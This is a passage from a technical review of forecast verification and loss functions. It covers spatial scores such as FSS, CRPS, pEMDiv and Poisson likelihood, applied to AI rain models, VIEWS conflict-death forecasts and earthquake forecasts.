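The thresholds in scores such as the Fractions Skill Score (FSS) make it hard to train a neural network on them. Training adjusts the network's weights using the derivative of the loss, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error. With a threshold of 10 mm, raising a forecast from 6 to 7 mm doesn't change the score, so the derivative is zero and doesn't indicate how to adjust the weights.

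One solution is to replace the sharp threshold τ with a smooth step:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − τ)/T))

Here x is the forecast amount and T sets the width of the step. With τ = 10 mm and T = 2 mm, a forecast of 8 mm counts as 0.27 of an event and one of 12 mm as 0.73. *AlignPre* (2026) uses this step to train a rain nowcasting model, with a loss of (1 − s)² for each missed event. This loss is steepest slightly below the threshold, at 8.6 mm in this example. At 2 mm it is only about 12 per cent as steep, so the worst misses have a weak influence on training. A larger T strengthens their influence but makes the step a less accurate approximation of the threshold. *Advanced Torrential Loss Function for Precipitation Forecasting* (2025) makes the critical success index (CSI) trainable with a related approximation, a smooth version of a random yes-or-no draw.

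Reinforcement learning doesn't need the derivative of the score. In *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion*, Sener, Avati and colleagues (2026) used it at Apple to train FitzRoy, a model that forecasts rain over the United States. They first trained the model to generate realistic rain maps. They then had it produce several maps for the same situation and ranked these by a reward that combines the FSS and the frequency bias at several thresholds. Further training made the model more likely to produce maps like the highest-ranked ones.

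The frequency bias belongs in the reward because, as Antonio showed, forecasting an event too often can raise the FSS. FitzRoy forecasts rain about as often as it occurs and heavy rain slightly too often. In tests on data from August 2024 onwards, it matched or beat leading physics-based and AI models in nearly all comparisons up to 24 hours ahead. A high FSS is weaker evidence of skill for a model trained on that score than for other models, but FitzRoy's distribution of energy across wavelengths, which was not part of the reward, also closely matches the radar observations.

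### What wide windows leave free

*Can we integrate spatial verification methods into neural-network loss functions* (Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) reports the most systematic early experiment with spatial losses. It used 336 networks, each trained with a different loss, to predict thunderstorms around Taiwan one hour ahead from satellite images. Of the losses, 48 used neighbourhoods of up to 25 by 25 cells, and 288 used filters that select a range of wavelengths. The losses used the networks' predicted probabilities directly, which avoids the threshold problem.

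Some losses failed because of how they treat correct negatives. The study's version of the Dice coefficient counts them as much as hits, so an empty map scores 0.99 if storms cover 1 per cent of the cells. Networks trained on it gave probabilities below 5 per cent nearly everywhere. CSI ignores correct negatives, and networks trained on it produced large areas with probabilities above 95 per cent.

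Wide windows of 25 by 25 cells instead produced checkerboard patterns in some probability maps, because errors in fine detail no longer affected the loss. Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff call this the excessive-freedom problem. It was worse with the wavelength filters, where the networks produced erratic signals at every wavelength the loss ignored. Adding an unfiltered term to the loss would constrain the networks, but the filtered and unfiltered terms would then need weights. Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff instead filtered only the observations, before training, so that any signal at an unwanted wavelength counted as an error.

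They kept the 120 networks trained on the FSS, the Brier score or cross-entropy (a logarithmic score), and ranked them on all 336 measures, grouping the measures by their 40 spatial filters. A network trained on the FSS came first for 39 of the filters. For 20 of those, the winner was trained with a window of a single cell, so it used no neighbourhood. Displacement probably matters little in a forecast just one hour ahead. In a two-hour test, networks trained with windows of 5 to 13 cells did much better, but the network trained on the single-cell FSS had failed to converge, so the comparison is weak.

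The networks trained on a filtered or neighbourhood FSS gave better-calibrated probabilities than the one trained on single cells. This fits the finding that the FSS rewards exaggerated probabilities most when the window is one cell wide.

### Localised losses at kilometre scale

On regional maps, the waves in the adjusted loss of Subich and colleagues stretch across the whole area, so the loss can detect that fine detail is missing but not where. Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Aware and Spatially-Localised Optimisation of Kilometre-Scale MLWP Models*, replace the waves with wavelets, short ripples that each cover a small part of the map. They split a field by scale, place and six orientations, apply the adjusted loss to each combination of scale and orientation, and use squared error for the coarse pattern that remains. When they blurred a temperature map of the UK, the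 corrections implied by the wave-based loss were spread across much of the map. Those from the wavelet loss were mainly over land, especially around mountains such as the Scottish Highlands, where blurring had removed the most detail.

Chappell and colleagues, at the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, trained three versions of a model with a 1.5 km grid over the UK, one each on squared error, the wave-based loss and the wavelet loss. They compared the forecasts for 2023 with observations from 114 weather stations. The squared-error version generally had a slightly lower RMSE, particularly for rain. The ranking usually reversed under High-Resolution Assessment, which treats the forecast cells around a station as an ensemble. The wavelet version generally had the better CRPS in windows of 3, 7 and 11 cells, most clearly for wind.

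The wavelet version also had the highest FSS for 24-hour forecasts of rain, for most thresholds and window widths. Its lead over the squared-error version was largest for heavy rain and wide windows. Chappell and colleagues attribute part of the gain to better placement, but much of it may come from forecasting heavy rain more often. The squared-error version forecast too little heavy rain, and in very wide windows the FSS depends only on the frequency bias. Raising that bias from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the FSS limit for wide windows from 0.80 to 0.98, even if storm placement doesn't improve.

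The comparison with the wave-based loss is also not entirely fair, because Chappell and colleagues used the wavelet loss for both the global and regional parts of the model, but the wave-based loss only for the regional part. All three versions still underestimated the heaviest rain.

### AI against physics-based models

Rankings of AI and physics-based models can also depend on the window. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) compared GraphCast with HRRR, a physics-based model run by the US weather service on a 3 km grid. The study used US weather station observations to score 973 forecasts of six-hour rain up to 48 hours ahead, from January 2022 to August 2024.

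A GraphCast cell covers about 21 by 27 km, so comparing single cells means comparing a large area in GraphCast with a small area in the other model. Loveday and Hertneky therefore also compared equal areas, using High-Resolution Assessment with a version of the CRPS that corrects for the number of cells. A weighted version measures performance on heavy rain only. It raises every forecast and observed value below a threshold to that threshold before calculating the score. The threshold at each station was the 99th percentile of six-hour rain in a reconstruction of past weather. If the threshold is 20 mm, a forecast of 5 mm has no error when 10 mm falls and an error of 30 mm when 50 mm falls.

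| Area compared | All rain (CRPS) | Heavy rain (weighted CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | HRRR better for the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better throughout |
| 21 by 27 km | HRRR better throughout | HRRR better only at short lead times |
| 63 by 81 km | HRRR better throughout | HRRR better only at short lead times |

Whether GraphCast or HRRR scores better for heavy rain in the first hours depends on the window. GraphCast scored better in the single-cell comparison even though it forecast heavy rain far too rarely, as one would expect from the double penalty. But the window does not fully explain GraphCast's results, since HRRR had no advantage for heavy rain at longer lead times even over equal areas. High-Resolution Assessment uses the window only for the forecast, so these results apply to probabilities read from the area around a station. Loveday and Hertneky chose the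 method because forecasters often read maps this way.

Point and neighbourhood scores agreed in a global study of atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that can bring extreme rain. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (Vicens-Miquel, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model AIFS with the US physics-based model GFS and the mean of the US ensemble GEFS. The study scored forecasts of 24-hour rain against satellite estimates for 3,564 events between April 2021 and December 2024. The FSS used windows of 15 by 15 cells, about 420 km from north to south, and the local 95th percentile of observed rain as the threshold.

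One day ahead, the AI models had an FSS of about 0.61 and the physics-based forecasts 0.22 to 0.24. The FSS used the same threshold for forecasts and observations, so the physics-based forecasts also scored lower for being too dry. The AI models also led on cell-by-cell CSI and correlation, and kept their lead through day ten. They were less accurate on amounts. They forecast moderate to heavy rain too often, and by day ten they underestimated rain where the heaviest amounts fell.

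The gap is large enough to call for caution. The correlation of the physics-based forecasts stayed below about 0.13 even one day ahead, while the AI models still reached 0.27 to 0.29 on day ten. This is hard to reconcile with the North American example, where all four forecasts had the rain band in roughly the right orientation at short lead times. Averaging an ensemble also normally raises the correlation, yet the GEFS mean did no better than GFS. A data-handling error, such as mismatched accumulation periods, could produce this pattern and would need to be ruled out. The AI models also started from ECMWF's analyses and the others from American ones. In addition, the first months of the test may overlap with GraphCast's training data, which run to the end of 2021.

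### Screening forecasts for the double penalty

Many comparisons of weather models still rely on squared error, so it helps to know how much of that error comes from displaced events. Lledó, Skok and Haiden (2024), in *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification*, propose splitting squared error into three non-negative terms, one linked to the double penalty. The total may underrate a forecast with a large share of its error in that term.

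Their conference abstract does not give the formulas, but a standard split shows how such screening could work:

MSE = (difference in means)² + (s_f − s_o)² + 2·s_f·s_o·(1 − r)

Here r is the correlation between the forecast and the observations, and s_f and s_o are their standard deviations. The table applies this to the 3 by 3 block of rain on the 10 by 10 grid, with errors summed over all cells.

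| Forecast | Mean | Variability | Alignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block four cells off | 0 | 0 | 18.00 | 18.00 |
| Same, with half the rain | 0.20 | 2.05 | 9.00 | 11.25 |
| Empty | 0.81 | 8.19 | 0 | 9.00 |

The displaced block has the largest total error, all of it in the alignment term. The empty map has no alignment error only because it has no rain to misplace, so the alignment term means little without the variability term. Once the blocks no longer overlap, neither the alignment term nor the total depends on the distance between them.

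Lledó and colleagues account for distance by linking the mean absolute error to the transport plan that moves forecast rain to where rain fell. If the forecast and observed maps have the same total rainfall and overlapping rain stays in place, each millimetre moved adds two millimetres of absolute error, one where it starts and one where it arrives. So if 60 per cent of the moved rain travels less than 100 km, those moves account for 60 per cent of the absolute error.

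A different three-part split leads to the opposite judgement of a sharp forecast. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) divides squared error into the uncertainty of the weather, minus the forecast's ability to distinguish situations, plus its miscalibration. Suppose the observed values are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with them. A forecast with realistic variability has an error of 1 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.00, and one with half the standard deviation has an error of 1 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.75. Both distinguish situations equally well, so the whole difference counts as miscalibration of the realistic forecast. This penalty is fair only if the map is meant to show expected amounts.

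## Conflict and earthquake forecasts on grids

Deaths in armed conflict occur in far fewer grid cells than rain does. VIEWS, an early-warning system run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), forecasts them monthly in half-degree cells, about 55 km wide at the equator. In a typical month about 99 per cent of these cells have no deaths, so a forecast of zero deaths in every cell is correct for nearly all of them.

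*Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) describes the competition VIEWS held in 2020. Teams forecast changes in violence in Africa for October 2020 to March 2021 and for a test period from 2017 to 2019. The target was the change in ln(deaths + 1) over two to seven months. On this scale, a rise from 0 to 10 deaths is a change of 2.4, and a rise from 100 to 270 is about the same as one from 1,000 to 2,700. The main score was squared error.

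### Predicting no change anywhere

Vestby, Brandsch and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting (de-)escalation of sub-national violence using gradient boosting*, entered two trained models and one that predicted no change in any cell. Between 1995 and 2019, 99.56 per cent of the observed changes were zero. The no-change model had a squared error of 0.032, compared with 0.047 for the organisers' trained benchmark. It also beat the team's gradient boosting model, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting earlier errors.

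A trained model can have a larger error than a forecast of no change and still contain information about the outcomes. One version of the gradient boosting model, which used data from the previous month, had a squared correlation with the outcomes of about 0.2, but its squared error was about 1.8 times that of the no-change model. Because the average change is almost zero, these figures imply that the standard deviation of the forecasts was about 1.45 times that of the outcomes. The table shows the effect of multiplying all the forecasts by the same factor.

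| Forecast | Squared error relative to no change | Concordance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No change anywhere | 1.00 | 0 |
| Trained model | 1.80 | 0.42 |
| Trained model × 0.69 | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| Trained model × 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Multiplying the forecasts by 0.31 turns a model that scores much worse than a forecast of zero into one that scores 20 per cent better, without adding any information. Vestby and colleagues multiplied their forecasts by 0.25 and found that the damped versions tended to have lower squared error.

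They recommend the concordance correlation in the last column instead:

2r·s_f·s_o / (s_f² + s_o² + (difference in means)²)

The score is 0 for an all-zero forecast. When the forecast and observed means are both zero, it equals the Fractions Skill Score with one-cell windows, applied to changes instead of events. It therefore favours forecasts that vary as much as the observations, even when smaller values would better estimate the expected change. It also gives no credit for a near miss.

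Using the change in deaths as the target causes a further problem. In 43 per cent of the cell-months with deaths, the same cell had none in the month before or the month after. These isolated deaths appear in the data first as a rise and later as an equal fall. A model with these deaths in its input data can predict the fall without forecasting anything about the conflict.

### Pseudo-Earth Mover Divergence

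The organisers also used the pseudo-Earth Mover Divergence (pEMDiv), which Kevin Greene and colleagues introduced in 2019, to measure distance. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022), in *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, argue that accuracy in direction, in location and in size are different goals, and that forecasters need to be clear about which they mean.

The measure treats the grid as a network and moves predicted amounts along its links towards the cells and months where the observed changes happened. The score is the total penalty, which is 0 for a perfect forecast, as it is with the Earth Mover's Distance. Unlike that distance, the measure allows the penalty for a move to depend on its direction, so a user could penalise a warning that comes a month late more than one that comes a month early. It also allows the forecast and observed totals to differ, with a penalty for adding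 or removing the surplus.

For illustration, suppose that moving one death across one link carries a penalty of 1, that adding or removing one death carries a penalty of 5, and that 10 people died in one cell.

| Forecast | Moving | Adding or removing | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths, 1 cell away | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 14 deaths, 1 cell away | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 deaths, 4 cells away | 40 | 0 | 40 |
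| No deaths | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 deaths, 8 cells away | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 10 deaths, 20 cells away | 0 | 100 | 100 |

With these penalties, a displaced forecast scores better than an empty one only if it is less than five cells off. Beyond ten cells, removing the deaths and adding them elsewhere incurs a smaller penalty than moving them, so the double penalty applies in full. The penalty for adding or removing deaths plays the same role as the reach in unbalanced transport, and a ranking is hard to interpret without knowing it.

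In the competition, the amounts were changes in logarithms, which do not add up as deaths do. A rise from 0 to 10 deaths in one cell is 2.4 units, but a rise from 0 to 5 in each of two cells is a total of 3.6 units. A forecast that splits the right number of deaths between two cells, when they all occurred in one, therefore has too large a total.

The rankings under pEMDiv and squared error overlapped. For October 2020, the grid model by D'Orazio and Lin had the lowest squared error, followed by those by Radford and by Lindholm and colleagues. The first two were also among the best four on pEMDiv, along with the models by Fritz and colleagues and by Chadefaux. The gradient boosting model by Vestby and colleagues changed position more, doing well on pEMDiv but poorly on the scores for single cells and months.

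Vestby and colleagues suggest this may be because monthly changes in single cells are mostly noise or because their model captures only the broad pattern of risk. They conclude that the model can roughly identify dangerous places and periods but not how violence rises and falls within them. A good pEMDiv is therefore limited evidence of forecasting skill, since wars tend to stay in the same regions and a fixed map of past violence might also be close to next month's deaths. A fair test of skill would report the pEMDiv of such a map for comparison.

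The competition's independent scoring committee based its accuracy award on squared error alone. It did not use pEMDiv because the measure was available only for the grid forecasts, not the country forecasts. Researchers at PRIO have also worked on a "multiplex" version of pEMDiv.

### The 2023/24 challenge

For its next challenge, VIEWS asked for probability forecasts of the number of deaths on a grid that now covered Africa and the Middle East. Thirteen teams took part, and each could submit up to 1,000 draws per cell and month. The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*). The other two were the ignorance score, which depends on the probability given to the observed range of deaths, and an interval score, which rewards narrow ranges that contain the outcome.

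None of the three gives a forecast a better score for placing events closer to where they occurred. Hegre and colleagues list "nearness" among the qualities they want, explaining that a forecast 100 km off is better than one 1,000 km off. They say CRPS has this quality only in part, because it measures how close the forecast number is to the observed number in the same cell and ignores the distance between cells.

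A forecaster can still allow for displacement in the forecast itself, as one of the organisers' benchmarks does. It treats the monthly death counts from a cell and its eight neighbours over 12 months as 108 equally likely outcomes. The table compares its CRPS with that of three other forecasts (lower is better). The figures come from *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team that took part in the challenge.

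| Year | Zero everywhere | Cell's own 12 months | Cell and neighbours | Munich team's main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.147 | 0.130 |
| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.101 |
| 2020 | 0.132 | 0.128 | 0.123 | 0.118 |
| 2021 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.928 | 0.925 |
| 2022 | 1.138 | 1.142 | 1.131 | 1.127 |
| 2023 | 0.224 | 0.524 | 0.250 | 0.215 |

Including the neighbours improved the score in all six years. The gain is only partly spatial, because 108 values describe a distribution better than 12, and quiet neighbours lower the forecast for a violent cell. Hegre and colleagues write that this benchmark does considerably better than the zero forecast. However, its six-year average CRPS is only about 0.2 per cent lower, and it scored worse than the zero forecast in 2018 and 2023.

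The real test ran from July 2024 to June 2025. In February 2025, PRIO reported that a VIEWS benchmark called Conflictology, which uses recent conflict history as the forecast, was leading for both countries and grid cells. In the final evaluation, the Munich team ranked first among the submitted grid forecasts, but that ranking alone does not show that its models overtook the benchmark.

### Averages dominated by zeros

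Mittermaier and colleagues doubted that such small differences in the average score meant anything. For their main model, the correlation between a year's average CRPS and its death toll was 0.99998. The average mostly reflects how violent the year was, so scores from different years aren't comparable.

To interpret small differences in CRPS, they simulated observations with a realistic share of zeros, along with nearly perfect forecasts. They then swapped some forecasts between violent cells and randomly chosen cells with all-zero forecasts. Swapping each additional 10 per cent of the violent cells' forecasts raised the average CRPS by 0.018 with the 2018 share of zeros and by 0.027 with the 2023 share. Their real model beat the best benchmark by 0.007 on average, equivalent to placing another 3 or 4 per cent of the violent cells' forecasts correctly. This percentage would be larger if the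 forecast amounts were also uncertain, because misplacement would then change the score less.

In this simulation, the penalty for an exchange between two cells is the same whether they are adjacent or at opposite ends of the continent. Each exchange adds both a miss and a false alarm, so a forecast with the right numbers of deaths scores worse than an all-zero forecast once about half of its violent cells are in the wrong place, much like the half-overlap rule for squared error.

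The team then scored each country separately and ranked their main model against five benchmarks. The table gives the average ranks on CRPS, where 1 is best.

| Forecast | All countries | Countries with deaths that year |
|---|---|---|
| Munich team's main model | 3.70 | 2.43 |
| Zero everywhere | 2.08 | 3.24 |
| Cell and neighbours, 12 months | 2.32 | 2.83 |
| Cell's own 12 months | 2.38 | 3.55 |
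| Last observed month | 2.60 | 4.24 |
| Cell's own 20 years | 4.85 | 3.91 |

Across all 80 countries, the model came fifth out of six. Of these countries, 32 had no deaths in any of the six years. The model always assigns a small probability to violence, so in these 32 countries it ranks below every forecast of zero, even when their scores barely differ. In the countries with deaths, it had the best average rank on all three scores.

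Ranking gives a small country as much weight as one with a large war, so a few deadly months no longer dominate the results. But selecting only countries where violence occurred during the forecast period gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate by predicting more violence everywhere, although the quiet cells within those countries limit the gain. Selecting countries by their deaths in the previous year would avoid this, because forecasters would know the selection in advance.

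The ranks on the ignorance score also need to be read with care. The challenge's rules expand every forecast to 1,000 draws and then add one draw to each of 11 ranges of deaths. The Munich team appears to have left out the expansion, because it reports a score of about 0.86 for the 12-month benchmark. Without the expansion, 12 correct zeros score −log₂(13/23) = 0.82, whereas 1,000 correct zeros score 0.014. Hegre and colleagues report scores of 0.08 to 0.10 for the same benchmark. The Munich model's scores of 0.07 to 0.09 are still better, but by far less than in the study's table.

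### Earthquakes and spreading the forecast

Seismologists also forecast rare events on grids, but their standard tests have no tolerance for displacement. A forecast gives the expected number of earthquakes λ_i in each cell i, often separately for each range of magnitudes. If n_i earthquakes then occur there and the counts follow Poisson distributions, the log-likelihood of the forecast is

ln L = Σ (n_i ln λ_i − λ_i − ln n_i!)

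The score is proper. Its first term rewards a high rate where an earthquake occurs, and its second subtracts the total number of earthquakes forecast, so a forecast can't score well just by raising the rates everywhere.

Suppose one earthquake will occur, with a 60 per cent chance of striking a particular cell and a 5 per cent chance of striking each of its eight neighbours. The table gives the log-likelihood of four forecasts, each with a total rate of 1. Higher values are better.

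| Forecast | Strikes the central cell | Strikes a neighbour | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 in the centre, 0.01 in each neighbour | −1.08 | −5.61 | −2.89 |
| 0.60 in the centre, 0.05 in each neighbour (true) | −1.51 | −4.00 | −2.51 |
| 1/9 in each of the nine cells | −3.20 | −3.20 | −3.20 |
| Equal rates in 10,000 cells | −10.21 | −10.21 | −10.21 |

If the earthquake strikes a neighbouring cell, the truthful forecast still scores far higher than an even spread over the whole map, because the forecaster put some probability in that cell. A forecaster who puts all the probability in the central cell gets a score of minus infinity in that case.

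There are good reasons to put the spatial tolerance in the forecast rather than in the score. Evaluators don't have to choose a window width after seeing the results, and forecasters can spread probability along a fault instead of in a circle. Users also see the real uncertainty on the map, whereas a tolerant score can hide it because a forecast that names a single cell may still score well.

Likelihood, however, depends only on the rates in the struck cells and on the total rate. A forecast that gives the struck cell a rate of 0.01 and the next cell 0.99 scores −5.61. It would score the same if the 0.99 were 1,000 km away, though an emergency service would much prefer the nearer miss. Spreading a forecast across cells also requires probabilities, so it does not help with a single simulated storm or a map with one number of deaths per cell.

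Rare events make the likelihood unstable too. In the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models experiment, teams submitted forecasts for 7,682 cells in and around California for 2006 to 2010. Only 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more occurred, in 22 cells, and more than half belonged to one sequence around a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2010. The Poisson formula treats the earthquakes as independent, so a ranking of the forecasts can rest on much less evidence than 31 independent earthquakes would provide.

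Seismologists also test whether a forecast is consistent with the data. They simulate many sets of earthquakes from its rates and check whether the likelihood of the real set is unusually low. A vague forecast can pass this test. If the rate is equal everywhere, every arrangement of the same number of earthquakes in separate cells has the same likelihood, so the test can't detect that the real earthquakes all struck along one fault. Comparing the likelihoods of two forecasts does reveal the vague one.

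Errors in the observations are a better reason to build some tolerance into the score. VIEWS uses half-degree cells partly because their size matches the estimated precision with which the locations of deaths are recorded. When a forecast is one cell off, it may therefore have the correct location for an attack that was recorded in the wrong cell. A forecaster could spread the probability across nearby cells to allow for these errors too, but the forecast would then be of where violence is recorded rather than where it happens.

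### When a near miss is useful

A near miss deserves credit if the user would have acted much the same on an exact forecast, with much the same benefit. In October 2020, violence by Islamic State fighters in northern Mozambique spread across the border into Tanzania, and most of the country-level models in the VIEWS competition missed it. A grid forecast that put the deaths in Tanzania in the neighbouring cell on the Mozambican side would have been a near miss.

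The effect of the forecast's displacement of about 55 km would have depended on who was using it. For an aid organisation with a depot that serves both sides of the border, the forecast would have been almost as good as an exact one. The Tanzanian authorities, deciding whether to protect or evacuate villages, would have had no warning for their own territory. A foreign ministry watching for new conflicts would have seen only the continuation of an old one.

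The aid organisation could add up the deaths in the depot's area for each forecast draw and for the observations, then calculate the CRPS of the totals. The score would still be proper, and it would not penalise a forecast for placing deaths in the wrong cells within the area. The Tanzanian authorities could do the same for the border districts on their side.

A network measure such as pEMDiv can also take the border into account. With the weights used above, moving 10 deaths to the next cell adds 10 to the score. If the link across the border has a weight of 12 per death instead of 1, and no other route has a lower total weight, moving them across would add 120. Removing the deaths and adding them on the other side adds only 100, so the measure counts the near miss as a miss and a false alarm. A round or square smoothing window would give a near miss the same credit whether or not it crossed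 the border.

PRIO-GRID, the grid that VIEWS uses, is too coarse for some users. It assigns each cell to the country that covers most of it and counts all deaths in the cell together. If a cell lies mostly in Mozambique, deaths in its Tanzanian corner count towards Mozambique when the cells are grouped by country. Users who care about the border have to go back to the locations of the individual events.
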